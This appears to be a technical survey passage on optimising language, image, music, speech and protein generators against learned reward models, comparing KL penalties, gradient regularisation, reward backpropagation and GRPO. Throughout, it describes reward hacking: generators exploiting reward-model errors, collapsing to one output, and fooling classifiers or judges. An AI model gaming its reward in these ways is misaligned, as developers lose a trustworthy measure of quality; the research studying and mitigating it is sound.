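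By the same arithmetic, the defence fails against repetitive text. If each repeated token has a log-probability of −0.1, the penalty for 100 tokens of repetition like that in Branwen's collapsed tunes is 29 points smaller than for ordinary prose. The penalty can also be too small to prevent fluent text that exploits the reward model. If an empty compliment lowers the text's log-probability by 15, it adds 1.5 points to the penalty, and a reward model that overvalues compliments may raise the reward by more than that.

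A KL penalty places a similar constraint on the generator's whole distribution. In the experiment with the maths judge, it raised the final accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model from 1.9% to 55.5%, preventing most of the damage. But when Ackermann and colleagues replaced the judge with a program that checked the answer and its format, the penalty lowered a smaller model's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2%. There was less to protect against in that case because the reward didn't depend on a judge that could be misled.

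The penalty also has to be strong enough. In Ono and colleagues' summarisation tests, the gold score collapsed at $\beta = 0.001$, both with ordinary training and with their remedy.

### Searching a space where every point is valid

Another approach is to optimise in the latent space of a decoder, a network that turns any vector in that space into plausible text or sound. Every optimised vector then corresponds to an output, and the decoder limits how strange that output can be.

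DiffRO's quality test gives a rough idea of how much protection a decoder provides. The networks after the generator turned tokens that scored 2.20 into audio that scored 3.77. But they did this by discarding most of the optimiser's changes, so they would also block real improvements. To avoid rewarding changes that the decoder removes, one would have to score the decoded output and pass the gradient back through the decoder. This is possible for audio because its values are continuous, but a text decoder has to choose discrete tokens, which again obstructs the gradient.

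### Preferring flat optima

Ackermann and colleagues suggest that many false peaks in the reward are narrow. If two responses mean nearly the same thing, people should like them about equally, so a large gap between their scores is probably an error. Their method, gradient regularisation, changes the objective to

$$J(\theta) - \gamma\,\|\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\|^2,$$

which favours weights around which the expected reward changes slowly. To estimate the effect of the second term, the program computes the policy gradient at the current weights, takes a small step along it and computes it again. In one of their set-ups this raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which hardly matters when generating the samples takes 7.4 seconds.

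These are some of the results. The first row gives the percentage of answers that a judge model preferred to reference answers, and the others give accuracy on school maths:

| Test | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General requests, 3B model | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| Maths, model as judge, 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |
| Maths, model as judge, 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
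| Maths, rule-based reward, 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |

Gradient regularisation did best in every row, and the gain was largest where the generator could confuse a judge. For the first row, the researchers tuned the strength of each penalty separately for every model size, which made the comparison fair to the KL penalty.

The supporting theory is less secure than the results. The proof assumes continuous outputs with normally distributed noise and a smooth reward, so it doesn't cover tokens. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that the method could favour a false peak that is wide and flat. A generator that has collapsed to always writing the same tune might be an example, because the policy gradient is almost zero and the extra term has nothing to penalise. The method may prevent collapse, but it doesn't push a collapsed generator out of that state.

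The term penalises the slope of the average reward with respect to the generator's weights. Someone who optimises a single text has no generator weights to adjust, so they would need to limit the reward model's slope with respect to its input, as Lin and colleagues did for TaylorGAN's discriminator.

### Trusting the reward model less where it is fragile

The remedy of Ono and colleagues concerns the sign of GRPO's update. If the reward model places a sample on the wrong side of its group's average, training moves in the wrong direction. To find the samples at risk, the researchers calculate how far the weights of the reward model's last layer would have to move to change the sign:

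$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j - \bar h\|}.$$

Here $A_j$ is the difference between the sample's score and the group's average, $h_j$ is the reward model's internal representation of the sample, and $\bar h$ is the group's average representation. Suppose two tunes both score 1 point above the average, at distances of 2 and 10 from the average representation. Their values of $\Delta$ are 0.5 and 0.1. A change one fifth as large would remove the more unusual tune's advantage, so the method gives it less weight. If $\Delta$ is below a chosen threshold, the method reverses the update.

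On the Reddit summaries, the gold model scored the 1-billion-parameter generator's output above the human reference in 60.0% of cases after training with the new method, compared with 21.0% after Dr.GRPO and 15.7% before reinforcement learning. With a different model of 1.5 billion parameters, the new method had no advantage over Dr.GRPO (66.0% against 66.9%). On general requests, Dr.GRPO lowered that model's win rate from 37.8% to 26.9%, while the new method raised it to 48.6%.

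The size of the first gain depends heavily on the baseline. Ackermann and colleagues also trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on the Reddit posts with the same gold model, and their ordinary GRPO with a tuned KL penalty reached 62.2%. The two experiments may differ in the proxy's training data, run length and other settings, and such choices evidently affect the outcome as much as a new algorithm does.

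Ono and colleagues tested an ensemble of reward models, which lowers the score where its members disagree. It did poorly, reaching only 6.1% with the 1-billion-parameter generator, less than before training. Its members were smaller than the single reward model, to keep the total size similar, but larger members didn't help either. Disagreement also can't reveal a fault that all the members share.

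### Correcting the score itself

*Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (Lochab and Zhang, 2025) adds a small network on top of an unchanged reward model. The network takes the reward model's internal representation $e$ of a text and a possible score $r$, and outputs a number $f(e, r)$ that is high when the score suits the text. To score a text, the program sets $r$ to the original score and adjusts it by up to 50 steps of gradient ascent on $f$. If the original score lies outside the range from −2 to 2, $r$ starts at a random point inside that range instead, so an extreme score doesn't simply carry over.

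The added network learns from the original comparisons, except for about a quarter of them, where the reward model disagreed with the human labels. Training adds random noise to the scores so that the network treats each one as approximate. With a reward model of 44 million parameters, the correction raised accuracy from 52.1% to 58.1% on pairs that test for harmless answers, but lowered it from 81.0% to 78.2% on ordinary chat. It also about doubled the time needed for scoring.

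Lochab and Zhang then trained a 1.4-billion-parameter generator with PPO. The gold score peaked higher and fell later with the corrected scores than with the original reward model or with ensembles. It eventually fell under every method, and a stronger KL penalty narrowed the differences between them. The correction depends on the original model's representation, so a text that distorts the representation can also cause errors in the added network.

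The method would also complicate gradient ascent on text, which Lochab and Zhang didn't try. The corrected score $r^*$ is the result of a search, and its derivative with respect to the representation is

$$\frac{\partial r^*}{\partial e} = -\frac{\partial^2 f/\partial r\,\partial e}{\partial^2 f/\partial r^2}.$$

This formula works if the search has reached a proper peak. If the starting point is random, the same text can lead to different peaks, and the gradient may jump between them.

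Adversarial training instead changes the reward model by adding difficult inputs to its training data. RRPO did this for emotional speech, and listeners found its output more natural than plain DiffRO's, although new human labels may account for part of the gain.

### Retraining on the failures

Rating the bad tunes and retraining didn't stop Branwen's PPO runs from collapsing. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) argues that retraining on a generator's own output can even reinforce the errors that the generator exploits.

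The generator decides which texts people compare next, and those comparisons change the reward model's weights. Ordinary training ignores this effect. Gauthier and colleagues show that a generator which took it into account would maximise

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) + \langle \bar g,\, I(x,y) \rangle.$$

The vector $I(x,y)$ describes how the reward model's weights would move if this output counted slightly more in its training data, and $\bar g$ is the change in those weights that would raise the generator's average score fastest. If people would rate a tune lower than the reward model does, the second term is normally negative, because retraining on that tune would lower future scores. The corrected reward therefore discourages the generator from exploiting an error that the next round of ratings would reveal.

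Calculating the term exactly would take too much computation for a large reward model. The simplest approximation compares an output's scores under the two most recent versions of the reward model. If a tune scored 3 before the last round of retraining and 1 afterwards, the first score was too high and the second may be too. The program therefore lowers the second score by an amount proportional to the drop of 2.

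Gauthier and colleagues tested a version for paired comparisons on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. In each of 500 rounds, the generator wrote eight answers, trained on the one with the best corrected score, and supplied new data for the reward model. On 817 questions about common misconceptions, a judge then compared the results with those of ordinary retraining. The corrected version won 242 comparisons, lost 201 and tied 374. A more exact correction won 440 and lost 256, but it chose among the answers using the true preferences, which a developer wouldn't have.

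The practical version's lead is small and seems to come from a single training run. The experiment didn't include a fixed reward model for comparison, so it doesn't show whether retraining helped or hurt. The researchers retrained only the reward model's last layer, which limited the errors that retraining could correct.

That limit probably matters, because in a simpler test with a known ideal output, ordinary retraining first approached the ideal and then drifted away from it, while the corrected method converged. Further tests showed that drift was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true quality, and that a larger model could substantially improve ordinary retraining. More varied counter-examples from gradient ascent would help Branwen's plan only if the reward model had enough capacity to learn from them.

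## Experiments where the output is continuous: images, recorded music and protein design

A reward gradient can't pass through the sampling of a discrete token. Pixel values and sound wave amplitudes are continuous, so reward gradients don't have this disadvantage relative to reinforcement learning when the output is an image or audio. The other two obstacles, adversarial inputs and off-manifold outputs, still apply.

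### From noise to an image

Most image generators are diffusion models or their close relatives, flow-matching models. In flow matching, a training program mixes each real image $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$,

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon,$$

and a network $v_\theta$ learns to predict the difference $\epsilon - x_0$ from the mixture. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise at $t=1$ and removes the noise in steps of size $h$:

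$$x_{t-h} = x_t - h\,v_\theta(x_t, t).$$

Suppose one pixel starts at 1.2 and the program takes two steps of size 0.5. If the network predicts 1.0 and then 0.6, the pixel moves to 0.7 and then to 0.4. If a slight change in the weights raised the second prediction to 0.62, the pixel would end at 0.39. The pixel's final value changes gradually with the weights, whereas a token changes abruptly when its probability crosses a threshold.

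The only randomness is in the starting noise, which doesn't depend on the weights, so backpropagation through all the steps gives an unbiased pathwise gradient without Gumbel-softmax. The gradient can be used to update the network's weights, or carried back to the starting noise to adjust it for a single image.

### Reward backpropagation against DDPO

*ImageReward* (2023) introduced a reward model trained on 137,000 comparisons by experts, and ReFL (reward feedback learning), a method that uses the model's gradient. ReFL stops at a random step near the end of generation, estimates the finished image in a single step and scores the estimate. It then backpropagates through only that single step.

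The rival method was DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimisation), from *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023). DDPO treats every denoising step as an action. Its sampler adds a little normally distributed noise at each step, so each step has a known probability, and the policy gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[r(x_0)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t)\Big].$$

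As with the tokens of a text, every step gets equal credit.

Later in 2023, two groups backpropagated through more of the process. Clark, Vicol and colleagues introduced a method called DRaFT in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023). They used it to train Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, to draw pictures of 45 kinds of animal that an aesthetic predictor would score highly. DRaFT raised the score more than 200 times as fast as DDPO.

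Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, reported a similar advantage for their method, AlignProp. On the same four graphics cards, AlignProp took 48 minutes to reach a score of 2.8 on a human-preference model, while DDPO took about 23 hours. However, the untrained model already averaged 2.74 on the training prompts, and AlignProp eventually reached 3.30, so the comparison covers only about the first tenth of AlignProp's improvement.

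People also compared the images, preferring AlignProp's image quality to DDPO's in 82.4% of 500 responses, and to the untrained model's in 79.2%. The two figures are close because DDPO had hardly changed the model, raising its score on new prompts only from 2.86 to 2.93. The human ratings show that the reward gradient improved the images, but not how AlignProp would compare with reinforcement learning that had run long enough to work.

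Memory was the main practical difficulty, because backpropagation needs the network's intermediate values from every denoising step. Training Stable Diffusion on one image normally takes about 20 gigabytes, so backpropagating through 50 steps would take about a terabyte. Prabhudesai and colleagues halved this by training a small add-on with 800,000 weights instead of the model's 800 million. They then stored only some of the intermediate values and recomputed the others during the backward pass, which reduced the total to 15 gigabytes but roughly doubled the work per training step.

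### How far back the gradient should go

Each denoising step multiplies the gradient by another Jacobian, as each step did for the simulated robot Ant. If every step stretched the gradient by 10%, 50 steps would multiply it by 117, compared with 40 billion for 256 steps. The number of steps doesn't grow with the size of the image.

Clark and colleagues found that backpropagating through more denoising steps made the gradients explode. Results got worse beyond 10 steps, and differentiating only the last step gave the best trade-off between reward and computation. This works because the same weights act at every step, so training on the last step also changes the earlier ones. Their best version adds fresh noise to the finished image a few times and sums the gradients of the last step, which reduces the variance. It learned about twice as fast as plain last-step training.

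Prabhudesai and colleagues found the opposite. With the same kind of add-on and the same preference model, backpropagating through one step gave an average reward of 2.91, ten steps gave 3.14, and a random number of steps between 0 and 50 gave 3.30. When they used all 50 steps every time, the model collapsed within two passes through the training prompts and then produced the same image for every prompt. The two groups trained on different prompts and may have used different learning rates, and neither paper explains the disagreement.

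Clark and colleagues also saw their images improve at first and then become nearly identical. They tried a KL penalty and early stopping, but scaling down the add-on's weights after training worked best. This moves the model part of the way back to the original.

Adversarial inputs can still occur when the output is continuous. In a further experiment, Clark and colleagues trained the generator to draw bears, dogs and mice that an image classifier would label as cats. The results were all proper images, and they fooled the classifier. The animals mostly kept their shapes but acquired cat-like textures.

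### Why reinforcement learning came back

*DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that by early 2025 production image and video models relied mostly on ReFL and DPO, because earlier policy-gradient methods became unstable with more than about 100 prompts. In May 2025, two groups adapted GRPO to flow-matching models.

GRPO needs varied samples and a probability for every step, but a flow-matching model is deterministic once it has its starting noise. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds noise at each step and corrects the direction of the step so that the overall distribution of images stays the same. Too little noise slowed learning, and too much ruined the images. Reward backpropagation does not need this added noise.

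In return, GRPO can use rewards that have no gradient. One of the Flow-GRPO rewards counts objects:

$$r = 1 - \frac{|N_{\text{drawn}} - N_{\text{requested}}|}{N_{\text{requested}}}.$$

Flow-GRPO raised the accuracy of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 63% to 95% on GenEval, a test of object counts, colours and positions. The training rewards followed the test's own rules, so part of the gain might be specific to the test. For example, if the prompt asked for four giraffes and a detector found three, the reward was 0.75. But the model also improved from 64% to 90% on kinds of object absent from its training. After training with two to four objects, its accuracy at drawing five or six rose from 13% to 48%.

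One could instead train a network to imitate such a rule and use the network's gradient, as Ahilan did with a rule about the letters "and". The survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) describes LaSRO, a method that does this for fast image generators. The network introduces errors of its own, which an optimiser can exploit.

Xue and colleagues give memory as another reason to avoid ReFL, especially for video, along with the engineering work it takes. Their own comparison on an older Stable Diffusion model shows little difference in final quality. HPS is a score learned from people's choices between images, and CLIP measures how well an image matches its prompt:

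| Score | Untrained | DPO | DDPO | ReFL | DanceGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.239 | 0.241 | 0.297 | 0.357 | 0.365 |
| CLIP | 0.363 | 0.367 | 0.381 | 0.418 | 0.421 |

ReFL achieved about 94% of DanceGRPO's improvement on both scores. So where a reward gradient was available, convenience was a stronger reason to use GRPO than image quality.

Reinforcement learning did not prevent reward hacking either. When Xue and colleagues trained FLUX, a larger image generator, on HPS alone, the images looked "oily" and the GenEval score fell from 0.659 to 0.561. Adding CLIP to the reward raised GenEval to 0.687. When Liu and colleagues trained on a preference model without a KL penalty, different starting noises led to nearly the same picture, as they had with DRaFT. Reinforcement learning and gradient ascent both maximise the average score, which is highest when the generator always produces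 its best-scoring image. The KL penalty preserved the variety but made training take longer.

### Reward gradients after GRPO

*Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (2025) reports that reward gradients noticeably changed FLUX's images within 30 training steps, while GRPO needed more than 100 for a comparable effect. A step takes a different amount of time in each method, so the difference in running time may be larger or smaller than the difference in steps.

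ByteDance, where part of the DanceGRPO team worked, returned to the reward gradient in 2026. Liang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LeapAlign*, wanted the gradient to reach the early denoising steps, which settle the layout of an image, without passing through everything in between. Their program generates an image normally and picks two moments, $k$ and $j$. It then pretends that the model jumped from $k$ to $j$ and from $j$ to the finished image $x_0$. A jump usually misses its target slightly, so the program substitutes the true value:

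$$x_0 = \hat x_0 + \text{stopgrad}(x_0 - \hat x_0),$$

where $\hat x_0$ is the point at which the second jump lands. This is the straight-through trick again, here used to shorten a chain instead of to bridge a discrete choice. The reward model scores the real image, and the gradient follows the shortcut.

ReFL scores its estimate of the finished image, which is a milder case of an off-manifold input. If a noisy picture could still become a cat facing left or a cat facing right, the best single estimate is a blur of both. The reward model therefore scores a blend, much as it does with soft tokens.

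Liang and colleagues report that LeapAlign beat DanceGRPO, another GRPO method and the earlier gradient methods when they trained FLUX. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching*, then compared several gradient methods with their own, FlowBP, which recomputes a few selected steps with gradients and treats the others as constants. These are some of their results on FLUX:

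| Method | Steps that receive a gradient | HPS | GenEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | none | 0.302 | 63.3 |
| ReFL | one late step | 0.393 | 65.9 |
| DRaFT, low-variance version | the last step | 0.390 | 68.3 |
| LeapAlign | two, early or late | 0.406 | 67.4 |
| FlowBP, best version | several, early or late | 0.413 | 69.9 |

Passing gradients back to the early steps helped less than expected from the argument about layout. Last-step DRaFT achieved 84% of LeapAlign's gain in HPS and scored slightly higher than LeapAlign on GenEval, which tests layout among other things.

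The main comparison doesn't include GRPO. DanceGRPO raised the HPS of FLUX from 0.304 to 0.372, using 384 images per training iteration compared with 64 for Wang and colleagues. That suggests that gradient ascent still improves the score more per image, but the tests used different prompts. Both methods also used HPS as the training reward, so part of the higher score could be over-optimisation. FlowBP also raised four other scores, but those came from learned evaluators too.

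Liang and colleagues try to limit reward hacking with the loss $\max(0, \lambda - r)$, whose gradient is zero once the reward $r$ exceeds $\lambda$. Wang and colleagues used the same kind of loss with $\lambda = 0.55$, but their trained models' average rewards were only 0.38 to 0.44, so the limit can rarely have applied.

### Optimising the starting noise of a piece of music

The closest relative of Branwen's proposal in recorded music is *DITTO* (2024). It leaves the weights of a diffusion model alone and optimises the starting noise $x_T$ of a single piece. *DITTO-2* (2024), a faster successor, states the objective as

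$$x_T^* = \arg\min_{x_T} \mathcal{L}\big(f(x_0),\, y\big),$$

where $x_0$ is the finished piece, $f$ extracts some feature of it, $y$ is the desired feature and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the mismatch. If $f$ extracts the melody and $y$ is a tune, the program listens to the current result through $f$, backpropagates the mismatch through all the denoising steps and adjusts the noise until the model plays the tune. This works because the starting noise determines much of what the finished piece contains.

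The generator serves as a decoder, but its output can still be strange. A random starting noise vector of 10,000 numbers almost always has a length close to 100, but the objective doesn't stop the optimiser from moving to a vector of length 150, which the generator was never trained on.

One could replace $f$ with a reward model to maximise a listener's predicted enjoyment instead. Clark and colleagues describe an image method, DOODL, that optimises starting noise for a reward in this way. It needs no training phase, but it must repeat the optimisation for every prompt, so it is much slower to use than a model with tuned weights.

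### Why notation behaves like text

An optimiser can raise a recorded note from 440 to 440.1 hertz, or lengthen it by a millisecond, and the result is still a recording. In ABC notation, notes change in discrete steps, such as from `A2` to `A3` or `B2`. If the gradient points towards a slightly higher pitch, the optimiser can make that change in the recording but may have no way to make it in the notation.

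How the generator represents the music matters, though, and many generators of recorded music use tokens. *WanSong v1.0 Technical Report* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a diffusion model from Alibaba that instead represents sound as about 43 vectors per second, each with 64 numbers, so a five-minute song has about 13,000 vectors. The model denoises them all together, so the gradient passes through the denoising steps rather than a chain of 13,000 choices. With a token-based generator of the same song, both the discrete draws and the long chain would be difficulties. DiffRO uses tokens despite these difficulties, but for speech, where the outputs are much shorter.

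### Tuning music on learned preferences

Token-based music generators have mostly followed the methods used for text. MusicRL applied reinforcement learning to Google's MusicLM, using a reward model trained on listeners' choices between pairs of clips. *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences* (2025) credits MusicRL with pioneering large-scale preference learning in music. *Rubric-Based Optimization for Text-to-Music Generation* (2026) notes that LeVo, a song generator, used DPO.

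Some generators with continuous outputs don't use the reward gradient, although they could. *DiffRhythm+* (2025) generates full-length songs by diffusion. Its developers scored each batch of songs with automatic aesthetic models, paired the best with the worst, and trained on the pairs with DPO.

WanSong uses the gradient of a reward model. Chen and colleagues trained three reward models on human comparisons, for musicality, accurate lyrics and agreement with the prompt, and then applied DPO followed by ReFL. They chose this order because DPO trains every noise level, including the high ones that determine the song's structure, while ReFL works only near the end of denoising, when little noise is left, and so mainly polishes details. They also found ReFL more prone to reward hacking.

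WanSong's developers don't test the model without the ReFL stage, so the stage's contribution is unknown. Their own judge model gave WanSong 5.49 out of 10 for musicality, against 4.18 for Suno v5, a commercial rival. Two outside evaluators found almost no difference. One gave both systems 6.17, and the other gave WanSong 4.55 and Suno 4.56. The developers argue that their judge is better because it was trained on 80,000 rated songs, many more than the others. But they don't say whether it shares data or weights with the musicality reward. If it does, WanSong may have learned to score well with that judge in particular.

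Newer reward models may make the gradient harder to use even for continuous sound. *MuseCritic* (2026) writes a critique of a song in words before predicting five aesthetic scores. Its developers trained a small song generator with GRPO on the average of these scores, using 500 prompts and eight samples for each. On every measure, this generator beat one trained with the same kind of reward model without critiques. GRPO can use such a score like any other, but a gradient would have to pass through the sampled words of the critique, so the problem of discrete tokens would reappear inside the reward model.

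### DNA and proteins

DNA and proteins are strings of symbols, like text, but with much smaller alphabets. DNA has four letters and proteins have 20 amino acids. A DNA sequence of 200 letters has only 600 possible one-letter changes, few enough to score every one, whereas a tune of 100 GPT-2 tokens has about five million possible one-token changes.

DRAKES, the method in *Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models via Reward Optimization* (2024), trains generators of such sequences by backpropagation. The generator is a discrete diffusion model, which fills in a masked sequence over several passes instead of writing from left to right. DRAKES replaces the random draws in each pass with Gumbel-softmax, so the gradient of a predicted property can flow back through the passes to the model's weights. The number of passes the gradient flows through need not grow with the length of the sequence.

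Its main experiments involved designing DNA that increases gene activity and proteins that keep their shape. One comparison removed the KL penalty to test how well it limits over-optimisation, a concern because the rewards came from trained predictors. A smaller experiment used the method to make text less toxic.

BindCraft designs proteins that attach to a chosen target protein, and it optimises each design separately, as Branwen wanted to do with tunes. The reward comes from AlphaFold2, a network that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins from their sequences. *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures* describes the procedure, which starts from a random sequence. AlphaFold2 predicts how the new protein and the target would fit together and outputs a confidence estimate for that prediction. BindCraft then backpropagates through this estimate to improve the sequence.

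A sequence optimised in this way could exploit AlphaFold2's errors, so BindCraft takes several precautions. By default, it uses five versions of the AlphaFold2 network to avoid the biases of any one of them, according to *Ovo, an open-source ecosystem for de novo protein design*. A different network then redesigns the parts of the protein that don't touch the target. Finally, another AlphaFold model and PyRosetta, a program that calculates structural and energy measures, help to reject doubtful designs.

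### What a laboratory test adds

All these checks are computations, and some of them may share AlphaFold2's mistakes. A laboratory measurement of whether two proteins bind doesn't depend on AlphaFold2, and the optimiser never receives a gradient from it. BindCraft reports that between 10% and 100% of the designs tested worked, depending on the target. Even at the lowest rate, testing 20 designs gives an 88% chance of finding at least one that works, so the gradient can be wrong most of the time as long as testing is cheap.

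Independent tests also show where the method stops working. In *Evaluating BindCraft for Generative Design of High-Affinity Peptides*, researchers used the unmodified program to design peptides, which are shorter than the proteins it was built for. They confirmed binding to MDM2, a protein involved in cancer, and to one site on another protein, WDR5. Their designs for the site where the immune proteins PD-1 and PD-L1 meet showed no detectable binding.

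These results show that gradient ascent on a learned score can produce sequences that work in reality, even sequences of discrete symbols. They don't show that it beats sampling, because that would require comparing both methods with the same predictor, filters and number of laboratory tests. Whether a protein binds its target is a physical fact that one experiment can settle. The nearest equivalent for music is a blind listening test, which can expose a tune that exploits the reward model but measures the taste of particular listeners.

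## What the training of deployed systems shows

Alibaba has released a speech system that it trained with a reward gradient. Large language model developers who publish their methods mostly use policy gradients, even when they score text with a differentiable reward model. Several explanations for this difference are plausible, but some fit only a few systems.

### Speech tokens that a recogniser can read

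*CosyVoice 3* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes the successor to the speech system in which Alibaba's researchers first tested DiffRO. The new system's language model has 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters and generates 25 speech tokens per second of speech. After pretraining, the researchers used DiffRO to train it through Gumbel-softmax.

One reason was the computation needed to produce audio. If a reward is calculated from finished audio, the networks that turn tokens into audio have to run on every sample. When Gao and colleagues timed reinforcement learning on CosyVoice 2, a step with a batch of 128 took 16.7 seconds on eight graphics cards, and decoding the tokens took more of that time than anything else. Du and colleagues were more concerned that different samples of the same sentence tend to sound alike once decoded, which gives methods that learn by comparing samples few differences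 to learn from.

DiffRO avoids both problems because its recogniser takes the tokens directly as input, and the tokens preserve most of the words. Du and colleagues inserted their tokeniser into a speech recogniser and tested it on recordings by volunteers. The tokeniser raised the error rate from 7.4% to 11.4% in English and from 8.6% to 9.2% in Chinese. The sequences are also short, at 250 tokens for ten seconds of speech.

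These are some of the error rates from a test of nine languages, in per cent:

| Model | Chinese | English | Japanese | Korean | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 3.89 | 5.24 | 10.4 | 12.8 | 6.68 |
| with DiffRO | 2.89 | 3.68 | 5.15 | 4.02 | 2.94 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 3.91 | 4.99 | 7.57 | 5.69 | 10.5 |
| with DiffRO | 3.01 | 3.71 | 5.27 | 4.01 | 2.72 |

DiffRO cut the error rate by 23% to 74%, depending on the language and the model. In all nine languages, the small model with DiffRO made fewer errors than the large model without it.

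On another test, recognisers made fewer errors on the large model's speech after this training than on human recordings (0.71% against 1.26% in Chinese, and 1.45% against 2.14% in English). With error rates this low, a further drop may only mean that the speech is easier for recognisers to transcribe. Du and colleagues' listening test compared model sizes and generations, but not versions with and without DiffRO.

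The training had side effects. The large model's similarity to the intended speaker fell from 0.720 to 0.695 in English, which Du and colleagues attribute to reward "hacking", in which the model concentrates on the rewarded property and may neglect others. They expect that a reward for similarity would help but could raise the error rate. Training for emotion raised the share of sentences that a classifier recognised as happy from 64% to 98% for text that gave no hint of the emotion, but it could make pronunciation worse. Gao and colleagues had seen a similar conflict in CosyVoice 2. When they rewarded several properties instead of recognition alone, the error rate in Japanese was 14.8%, compared with 8.38%, though Chinese improved slightly.

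Alibaba later published the weights of a small CosyVoice 3 model in two versions, a base version and one marked "RL". In the results listed with FunAudioLLM's *Fun CosyVoice3 0.5B 2512*, the "RL" version has a lower English error rate (1.68% against 2.24%) but also lower speaker similarity (69.5 against 71.8). This matches the trade-off in the paper, although the label doesn't identify the training method. Research on the approach has continued with *HPRO* (2026), a method for emotional speech that uses separate rewards for short frames of sound, words and whole sentences, and sends their gradients through Gumbel-softmax tokens.

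### What language model developers use

Three technical reports from 2026 describe the training of large language models in some detail, and all three use policy-gradient methods that compare samples within a group. DeepSeek used GRPO to train a set of specialist models for *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), whose larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters. *GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese company Z.ai, describes training agents with a similar method that subtracts the group's average reward from each sample's reward. *Rufus-Air*, by Chang, Cheng and colleagues at Amazon (2026), gives a recipe for training an open model with 106 billion parameters. The last stage uses GRPO with a learned reward model.

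*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls GRPO "rapidly becoming the standard" for training agents. One reason is that it has no value network, so it needs less memory than PPO. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) puts its memory use at about 60% of PPO's, and *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) at roughly half. This saving helps explain why GRPO displaced PPO, but it doesn't show that GRPO is better than a reward gradient, which doesn't need a value network either.

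### Rewards without gradients

A more relevant change is that unit tests, answer checkers and theorem provers have replaced the learned reward model in much of this training, as *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes. Suppose a program fails its tests because it contains `<` where it needs `<=`. Correcting that token changes the reward from 0 to 1, but there is no halfway version to test, so there is no gradient to follow.

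After ordinary fine-tuning, the Rufus-Air recipe has seven stages of reinforcement learning, and only the last has a reward model of the kind that Branwen had in mind:

| What the stage trains | Source of the reward | Reward gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and coding (two stages) | Automatic checks | None |
| Following instructions | Language model as judge | Possible, through the judge's verdict |
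| Using tools and repairing software (two stages) | Rules and program tests | None |
| Searching the web | Language model as judge | Possible for the answer, blocked at each search |
| Open-ended answers | Learned reward model | Available |

Tool calls block the gradient even when the final reward is differentiable. An agent that searches the web writes a query, reads the results and then writes an answer. The reward's gradient could show how to change the answer, but it can't pass back through the search engine to the query. GLM-5's developers built more than 10,000 environments in which an agent works on real software problems or in a terminal, and the gradient is blocked in the same way whenever the agent runs a command. Policy-gradient training can still reinforce the query or command, because it differentiates only the probability of the tokens that the agent wrote.

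Judges can give a usable gradient. A judge that writes an assessment before its score puts sampled tokens between the answer and the reward, but one can hold the assessment fixed and differentiate the probability of the final verdict. Grad2Reward differentiated a judge's verdict and used the gradient to divide credit among tokens, with good results. Holding the assessment fixed would make the gradient another approximation, because it would miss any effect that a change in the answer has on the assessment.

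### A stage that could have used the gradient

The last stage of Rufus-Air is the best test of the other explanations, because its reward comes from an open reward model with 8 billion parameters. Chang and colleagues trained on 75,815 prompts from a public collection, using the reward model's raw score with a penalty for long answers. On a set of hard prompts, the win rate against an early GPT-4, as scored by a judge model, rose from 83.1% to 89.1%. In creative writing, it rose from 38.6% to 53.0%.

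They preferred reinforcement learning to DPO because reinforcement learning applies the reward to the generator's own answers. Gradient ascent on the reward would do the same, but it would have been difficult in practice because the generator, a GLM model, and the reward model, built on Qwen3, split text into tokens differently.

Different vocabularies can't explain the general preference for policy gradients. In DeepSeek-V4, the generator is also the judge, so both use the same vocabulary. DeepSeek trains the model for both roles at once and has stopped using reward models that output only a number.

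I think the quality of the reward mattered more in Rufus-Air than the speed of the optimiser. Chang and colleagues warn that a higher score doesn't always mean a better answer. With prompts from a more varied collection, the score rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. Chang and colleagues put training against the reward model last to limit how long the generator could exploit it, and released the generator from iteration 29. A faster optimiser would have saved little time and might have led the generator to exploit the reward model's errors sooner.

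Other developers also worry that generators will exploit reward models. *GLM-5* reports that numerical reward models give consistent scores and make training efficient, but are easier to exploit than judges that write their assessments, which are noisier. Developers therefore have the least trust in numerical models, which are the easiest to differentiate. Z.ai combines both kinds with fixed rules.

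### The memory for a long answer

The answers themselves have become very long. Chang and colleagues first allowed up to about 64,000 tokens per answer when training on code, and later doubled the limit. A soft token needs a weight for every entry in the vocabulary, so a 10,000-token answer over a vocabulary of 32,000 needs

$$10{,}000 \times 32{,}000 = 320 \text{ million}$$

weights. Keeping only the 256 most probable tokens at each position reduces this to 2.56 million. The table converts these numbers to memory at two bytes each, ignoring the small extra cost of recording which 256 tokens were kept:

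| Stored for one 10,000-token answer | Numbers | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Soft tokens, vocabulary of 32,000 | 320 million | 640 MB |
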